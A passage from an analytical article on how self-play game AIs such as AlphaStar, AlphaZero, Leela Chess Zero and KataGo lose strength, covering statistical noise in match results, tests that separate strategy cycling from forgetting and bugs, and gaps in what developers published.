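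Draws reduce the noise. If half the games are drawn and each side wins a quarter, two standard errors over 200 games fall to 5 points. Repeated games add no new information, so 200 games with the same opening moves may count as far fewer. If two checkpoints each play 200 games against a third opponent instead of each other, the errors combine and the margin on the difference between their scores grows to about 10 points.

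### Picking the worst of many

A developer who investigates the lowest point on a chart is selecting for bad luck. Suppose 30 equally strong checkpoints each play 200 games against a fixed opponent of the same strength. On average, the worst will score about 43%, which looks like a fall of 50 Elo. At least one checkpoint has about a 50% chance of scoring more than two standard errors below its true level. The best and worst will typically appear about 100 Elo apart. With 100 checkpoints, the worst will score about 41% on average.

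The remedy is to play a new match and ignore the games that drew attention to the checkpoint. A real weakness will show up again, while a lucky or unlucky score will usually move back towards 50%.

AlphaStar's measure of forgetting is the lowest win rate against any past version. Noise pushes such a minimum down, so the 46% for plain self-play may be slightly too low. But the same bias affected the mixed scheme, which scored 71%, so it can't easily explain the gap between the two. It also can't explain the 1% win rate of ROA-Star's copy of the AlphaStar league against its hardest opponent.

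Noise can also look like cycling. Thirty players form 435 pairs, but differences in strength can account for only 29 independent differences among them, so about 93% of the noise ends up in the cyclic part. If all 30 players were equally strong and each pair played 200 games, the ratio $I$ would be about 2.4, which would suggest a strongly cyclic game even though the results were due only to luck. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* finds that a firm estimate can take more than 1,000 games per pair even with three players, though a rough indication takes far fewer.

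Singh and Davidov developed a test that compares the squared remainders with what noise alone would produce. In simulations with 30 players and two small loops, it detected the cyclic part 82% of the time, compared with 8% for counting loops. The test is designed for margins of victory, and its version for wins and losses is less developed.

After detecting a cyclic part in the match results, a developer needs to locate it. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) describes a way to explain the cyclic part with as few elementary loops as possible. The developer could use those loops to choose which checkpoints to test again.

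### Tests beyond match results

A program's prediction errors can help distinguish overfitting from forgetting if the developer keeps two sets of positions out of training, one from recent games and one from much earlier games.

| | Error on recent training games | Error on recent games kept out of training | Error on old positions kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Low | High | Usually high |
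| Forgetting | Low | Low | High |

Testing only on recent games can miss forgetting because those games may not contain the forgotten positions. ELF OpenGo's ladder test worked because it used a fixed set of positions. Old game results can be wrong, though, if early players often misplayed the position, so correct moves are a better test when developers know them.

To look for a bug, developers can load the same weights into a second implementation and give both programs the same positions. The policy and value outputs before any search should match apart from rounding. This test is much more sensitive than comparing match results, since a small error in one input may change the probabilities long before it changes match results measurably. It would reveal an input that is missing in one program, but not a bug that both share or a fault in the training data. Leela Chess Zero's misplaced move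 counter was in the training data, so two programs with no bugs in their playing code could have produced matching outputs from a badly trained network.

The best way to identify a cause is to repeat the run with one change undone. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint, and each needs several repetitions because training involves chance. Ding did something close to this with five pairs of runs. One version continued to train mainly against recent checkpoints and stopped improving after about 3 million steps. The other switched to a wider range of past opponents at that point and improved until 5 or 6 million. This suggests that the narrow choice of opponents limited the first version. However, the switch also raised the share of games against scripted opponents from 5% to 10%, so it changed more than one thing.

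*Digital Red Queen* (2026) applied the same idea to Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. Language models wrote the programs, and each new one had to compete with earlier winners. Increasing the number of earlier winners from one to ten cut the number of three-program loops by 77%. This is better evidence about cycling than a rise in rating would be, because the study measured loops directly.

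A game that doesn't cause cycling can serve as a control. *GARIP* (2026) tested a method with a moving reference policy, similar to DeepNash's, on several games. In a game without cycling, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and a newly trained opponent won only 25% of games against it. This supports the view that the moving reference works by reducing cycling. If the moving reference had helped just as much in that game, its success in the others would have been weak evidence that cycling was the problem.

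### Verdicts on the cases

In the table below, a cause is *established* if a direct measurement or controlled comparison supports it. It is *probable* if the evidence favours it but other explanations remain, and *undecided* if the evidence doesn't favour it over the alternatives.

| Case | Established | Probable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's small self-play tests | – | Forgetting, from a lack of past opponents | A full strategy cycle |
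| AlphaStar's main league | Some older agents beat newer ones | – | A strategy cycle during training |
| Ataraxos's loss of variety | – | Weakening the penalty too quickly | – |
| OpenAI's 2017 bait and counter | – | A new strategy followed by its counter | A full strategy cycle |
| OpenAI Five's buyback problem | – | Giving the network full control at once | – |
| Rerun's fall in rating | The Divine Rapier triggered it | – | Why the item had this effect |
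| Capture the Flag agents stop following teammates | – | – | Better cooperation, a counter by opponents or drift |
| ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes | Forgetting after learning-rate cuts | – | Why the cuts had this effect |
| ELF OpenGo's changing strength | – | – | A strategy cycle, changing ladder habits or another training fault |
| Leela Zero's network 157 beats 176 | – | The larger network's slower search | – |
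| Leela Chess Zero, spring 2018 | – | Overfitting | The share due to input faults, search settings and resignations |
| Leela Chess Zero's apparent fall in test10, July 2018 | – | – | Overfitting or noise |
| Leela Chess Zero's test20 rating drops | – | Faulty starting weights and changes to the resignation threshold | How much each contributed |
| KataGo and the flying dagger | – | Too few examples in self-play | – |
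| KataGo's 22-point loss | – | – | Outside positions, a limit at that learning rate or noise |
| KataGo and encircling groups | – | Too few examples in self-play | The role of network design |

No strategy cycle reaches the "established" column. That isn't evidence that none occurred, because the deciding matches are often missing.

The Divine Rapier is the only cause in the table that a developer established by repeating a training run with one thing removed, but OpenAI ran each version only once. Most of the other causes are at most probable because developers changed several settings at once while trying to rescue expensive runs.

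### When a fault leads to forgetting

Some cases fit more than one category. A fault can narrow the range of games that a program plays, and the program can then forget how to handle positions that no longer appear. Fixing the fault doesn't immediately restore that knowledge.

Suppose A, B and C are equally strong checkpoints. A later checkpoint, D, has a fault that reduces its score to 40% against B and C. The fault has also removed early attacks from its training games, so D has forgotten how to stop A's rush and scores only 20% against A. The strengths in this table predict that D would score 29% against A and 34% against B and C. The cyclic part therefore shows that D does worse against A than its general weakness explains. But there is no loop, because D scores below 50% against all three, and the calculation can't show that the fault caused the forgetting.

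ELF OpenGo's resignation problem, which filled the stored games with White wins, could have developed this way. If the problem had continued, the network would also have seen fewer positions in which Black could recover. Tian and colleagues corrected the imbalance but didn't test whether the network had forgotten any positions.

Restarting training can also narrow the data. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), KataGo's default training window starts at 250,000 positions and grows with the total number generated. By the paper's formula, the window would hold about 34 million positions after a billion had been generated. If a developer kept the trained network but not its old data, the window would shrink back to 250,000. The researchers loaded the old data because they expected such a small window to cause overfitting. It would also contain few examples of rare positions,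 so the network could forget them.

To separate the effects of a bug in play from those of forgetting, a developer can first fix the fault without changing the network's weights. Any strength that returns immediately was lost to a bug in play. The developer can then train two copies of the network, one on new games alone and the other on new games mixed with positions from before the fault. If only the second copy quickly recovers against the old opponents, forgetting probably caused the remaining losses.

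Leela Chess Zero's developers tried a related test in May 2018 by returning to an earlier checkpoint but keeping the newer games. If the earlier network had declined in the same way, the cause would probably have been the games or the training settings, not damage already in the later network's weights. They didn't publish a separate result for the test.

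## What developers report and what they leave out

Testing for a strategy cycle requires playing saved checkpoints against each other. The companies mostly published charts and selected results from such games. The volunteer projects let anyone download networks and run the matches, but their records also have gaps.

### What each project made public

| Project | Code, networks and games | Results between checkpoints | Faults and failed runs |
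|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Pseudocode for AlphaZero, selected games | Rating curves | Little in the papers, more in interviews |
| AlphaStar | Pseudocode, replays of games against people | Charts, a measure of forgetting, a count of loops | Forgetting in small tests |
| Capture the Flag agents | Method described in a long supplement | A rating curve | Defeats by two testers, in the supplement |
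| OpenAI Five | Method described in the paper | A rating curve, a few matches between distant versions | Many described, but the list of surgeries omits reversed ones |
| ELF OpenGo | Code, 1,500 networks, 20 million training games | Three rating curves, win rates against three prototypes | Several described in the paper and slides |
| Leela Zero | Code and networks | Promotion matches, volunteers' own tests | Scattered through forum threads |
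| Leela Chess Zero | Code, networks and training games | Rating matches, volunteers' own tests | A wiki page, release notes and forum threads |
| KataGo | Code and networks | Ratings with a fixed amount of search | Some in release notes and the training history |

Released networks are the most useful of these, because outsiders can use them to run matches that the developers didn't. A volunteer who did this found that Leela Zero's network 157 could beat network 176. A full table of results between checkpoints would be nearly as useful. Playing every pair among 30 checkpoints 200 times would take 87,000 games, about 0.4% as many as ELF OpenGo played in training, so the computation required doesn't alone explain why so few developers publish such a table.

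OpenAI's paper presents the buyback problem as solved and gives a cause and a remedy, while Leela Chess Zero's wiki page and forum threads on its 2018 rating fall include network numbers, mistaken guesses and conflicting test results. The paper is easier to follow, but readers have to take its explanation on trust. The Leela Chess Zero pages show that the rating also rose after two earlier fixes, which weakens the developers' conclusion.

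Public records are incomplete too. A Leela Zero user mentioned a bug that had slowed the first 800,000 games but didn't say what it was, and Wu didn't name the bugs he fixed after KataGo's first run. Records can also become unusable. DeepNash's code no longer works, and Leela Chess Zero's developers didn't know in April 2026 whether they could recover all the data from a failed storage server.

### What outsiders could check about AlphaStar

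Other teams used AlphaStar's pseudocode to build similar leagues, and Huang and colleagues used its replays to find games it lost to cannon rushes. Neither is enough to check the claim that AlphaStar's league didn't cycle, because that claim depends on games between the league's own agents.

Vinyals and colleagues tested each race's main agent online before league training, after 27 days and after 44 days. The replays can show how an agent's style changed between those tests, but not whether the final agent could beat the one from day 27, because the agents were playing people. A rebuilt league can't answer that question either, because it may behave differently from the original.

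### ELF OpenGo's two networks

ELF OpenGo's best-known result, 20 wins in 20 games against professionals, came from a prototype network whose training nobody can repeat. Tian and colleagues trained it with an experimental mix of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero methods, and chose not to give further details because they changed the code during the run. Anyone can download the prototype and study its play, but there is no comparable record of how its strength changed during training.

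The second network, whose training the paper documents, didn't play those professionals. The team inferred that it was superhuman because it was stronger than the prototype. That is a reasonable judgement of general strength, but a professional might still have found a weakness that the prototype didn't expose.

The team compared checkpoints and released the second network from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million. This is a sensible way to choose a network for people to use, but if developers published only the chosen network, readers wouldn't know that the run had ended with a weaker one. Tian and colleagues avoided this by also publishing the later results.

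The chosen network led the prototype by about 80 Elo points more than the last network from the run did. Some of that difference may be luck, because the team picked the best of many checkpoints. The paper doesn't say whether the team measured the lead in new games after choosing the network.

Elsewhere, the paper reports unflattering details. It shows sudden drops in the prototype's estimated chance of winning during games against the professionals, and links them to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage but couldn't keep it, so the 20–0 score alone would have hidden the problem. One chart of the second network's progress omits the start of training, and its caption explains that early overfitting had filled the data with short games.

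### Settings that DeepMind left out

Tian and colleagues also list details they found missing or ambiguous in DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. These include the search's PUCT constant and the size of AlphaZero's training window. They tried PUCT values of 0.5, 1.5 and 5 in shortened training runs, and 1.5 was clearly best.

When Leela Chess Zero's rating fell in 2018, its developers suspected a change to the same constant. Some setbacks in re-creations of AlphaZero may therefore come from settings their developers had to guess. The number of setbacks in those projects can't show how many DeepMind had in its own runs.

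### AlphaZero's smooth rating curves

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) plots one rating curve per game over 700,000 training steps. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after about 300,000 steps and the shogi program Elmo after 110,000. In Go, it took 74,000 steps to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

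These results show that AlphaZero wasn't only going round in circles, but like AlphaStar's ratings, the curves could hide losses to particular older versions.

The article says that training "achieved similar performance in all independent runs" and refers to a chart in the supplement. The main text doesn't give the number of runs. Similar performance is good evidence that the method's success wasn't a fluke, but weaker evidence about setbacks, because two runs can reach the same strength even if only one of them had setbacks along the way.

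A few runs without a serious setback are weak evidence that setbacks are rare. If one run in five had a serious setback, a set of five runs would still have none about a third of the time. Five runs without one would rule out only rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in five would take 14 such runs.

DeepMind later gave fuller figures for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of a game's rules for itself. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020) reports ten separate training runs on each of five Atari video games:

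| Game | Mean score | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 747 | 230 | 31% |
| Gravitar | 10,339 | 4,790 | 46% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 210,060 | 15,521 | 7% |
| Q*bert | 237,394 | 193,266 | 81% |
| Seaquest | 806,234 | 330,129 | 41% |

A single run would have represented MuZero fairly well on Ms. Pac-Man but could have been very misleading on Q*bert. MuZero wasn't playing against itself in these games, so the figures don't show how much board-game runs vary.

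### Repeated runs in 2026

Researchers can repeat training runs more often on small games. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) trained each AlphaZero configuration five times on Connect Four and on a 7×7 version of Hex, and reported averages with 95% confidence intervals. These games are small enough for the researchers to work out the correct result of every test position, so they can measure a network's errors directly, without relying on its results against other networks.

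*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) compared five self-play runs of a game in which players give each other hints. The runs agreed closely on common types of play and differed on rare ones. For one rare type, the study's measure ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 percentage points across the five runs. Each type with a large unexplained difference made up less than 1% of plays.

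If large Go and chess systems behave similarly, a single run may reliably show how a method usually plays but not how it handles rare positions. Forgetting is also easiest to miss in these positions, because they have little effect on ratings.

### What Silver said about AlphaGo Zero

In a Reddit Q&A after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out, one commenter complained that the paper hardly discussed why training had been so stable. David Silver replied that tree search made each update more reliable than in ordinary reinforcement learning, which can forget earlier improvements.

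Thomas Anthony, who had developed a very similar method, gave a fuller explanation. If a network has a weakness that a copy of itself could exploit, then without search it first learns to steer games towards the weakness and only later learns to defend against it. A search that looks ahead to those positions can find the defence first. Anthony also reported that his training stayed stable when he replaced all the stored games after every round, so a slowly changing training window wasn't essential. The commenter objected that DeepMind had published no experiment comparing self-play with and without search.

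Later in the session, Silver wrote that DeepMind's first attempts at learning entirely from self-play had been "quite unstable". He didn't say how many attempts DeepMind had made, or whether the instability involved cycling, forgetting earlier skills or some other failure. Anyone counting setbacks would need to know about these runs. The smooth training that DeepMind reported came from a method it chose after others had failed.

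Silver also said that very late in training, AlphaGo Zero briefly tried opening on the 6-4 point, an unusual choice near the corner, before returning to the ordinary 3-4 point. This return to an earlier tactic doesn't show a strategy cycle. The two openings may have been almost equally good, so small changes in the network could have changed which one it chose.

The 2018 AlphaZero article includes charts of how often AlphaZero played popular human openings in chess and shogi at each stage of training. These charts could reveal similar changes, but they don't show whether AlphaZero dropped an opening because newer versions had learned to beat it.

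### Claims that nobody else could test

Some of DeepMind's answers on Reddit would have been easy to check with the trained network. David_Silver wrote that the fully trained AlphaGo Zero had read every meaningful ladder correctly in the games the team analysed. ELF OpenGo, however, kept making ladder mistakes. DeepMind's network may have been better, or its games may have contained fewer difficult ladders. Testing AlphaGo Zero on ELF OpenGo's set of ladder positions would help show which explanation is right, but DeepMind didn't release the network. Silver said the code was too intricate to publish.

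Another user asked whether AlphaGo could solve problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, the old Go problem that Wu later used to train KataGo. Silver replied that Fan Hui, a professional player who worked with the team, thought it would. Silver didn't report a test, and Wu later knew of no program that had done well on the problem before his specially trained KataGo.

DeepMind also published only a selection of AlphaZero's games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, DeepMind released ten games from the first 100-game match against Stockfish, then about 200 games with the final paper, which reported a 1,000-game match. The selected games illustrate how AlphaZero played, but readers can't use them to estimate how often it made a particular kind of mistake.

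### AlphaGo's "delusions"

The original AlphaGo is the clearest example of a system with a fault that Silver described more fully in interviews. In the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, in which it misjudged part of the position for tens of moves. The team knew this before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. At that rate, the chance of at least one delusion in five games was about two in three, and Silver predicted that AlphaGo would win 4–1.

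Even developers with full access to a system can mistake good play for a fault. AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee Sedol after he played a sequence it hadn't predicted. In the fifth game, the team was convinced that AlphaGo was misjudging the position again, and realised only in the last few moves that it had judged the position correctly.

In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, published in Communications of the ACM, Silver said the team had collected 100 positions that caused delusions. By the end of training, AlphaZero evaluated all 100 correctly, without any training aimed at them. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order.

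The test is useful evidence against frequent forgetting, since the positions stayed the same and the pattern repeated across runs. But the main text of the 2018 article doesn't mention it, and Silver didn't give error rates during training. A curve like the one for ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes would show whether any delusion came back after AlphaZero had corrected it.

The test also covers only known mistakes. The team collected positions that AlphaGo had misjudged, so a new network could handle all of them and still misjudge others. Several open-source programs based on similar methods later turned out to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. Outsiders couldn't check whether AlphaZero shared that weakness.

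### Do developers under-report setbacks?

Developers usually publish a system because it worked. They may abandon a run that goes badly, undo a harmful change or adjust the settings until training is stable. Suppose developers start ten runs, four of which cycle, then abandon three of those four and report only the other seven runs. The published rate of cycling would be one in seven, or 14%, when the true rate was 40%.

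There is good evidence for some of this filtering. Silver acknowledged the unstable early attempts, and OpenAI left reversed surgeries out of its published list. It is much less clear that the missing setbacks were strategy cycles. Silver's "unstable" could refer to several kinds of failure, and OpenAI's known problems mostly arose from changes to the game or the network. Training probably went backwards more often than the record shows, but the record doesn't allow a good estimate of how often cycles were the cause.

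Some omissions are due to limited space rather than an attempt to hide something. The 2018 AlphaZero article covers three games in five pages, so it necessarily omits a great deal. Other papers report embarrassing results without any obvious pressure to do so. OpenAI described how the Divine Rapier made its second agent worse, and Tian and colleagues reported that another 500,000 steps of training brought almost no improvement.

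Some developers have a reason to report cycling or forgetting. Vinyals and colleagues wanted to show that StarCraft needed a league, so a poor result for plain self-play supported their argument. Developers are therefore likely to report more setbacks in the methods they are trying to improve on than in the systems they are introducing.

Volunteer projects, by contrast, overreport setbacks because people post their suspicions before testing them. Leela Zero users, for example, said the project was stuck after a few days without a promotion. A single fall in rating can also produce several threads with different explanations, so counting these reports would exaggerate the number of both setbacks and causes.

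### Frequencies that the record can't establish

These reports are not enough to calculate what percentage of self-play runs cycle. Doing so would require a list of all the runs, including abandoned ones, and the same test for cycles in each. Most of these systems have only one or two well-documented main runs.

It is also unclear from the published reports whether StarCraft systems cycle more often than Go or chess systems. There are theoretical reasons to expect that they do, but AlphaStar's developers searched for cycles in about 130 million games, and the AlphaZero article reports no such search, so some of the apparent difference may come from how hard people looked.

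Leela Chess Zero's developers and users discussed problems in public as they happened. A company could have had just as many problems and mentioned only the few it learned from. The project's long list of faults therefore does not show that volunteers run training less reliably than companies.

The later StarCraft and Stratego teams didn't report any cycles, but they built in precautions from the start and seldom published a full-scale run without them. Their results therefore can't show how often the same systems would have cycled under plain self-play, or that cycles have become rare.
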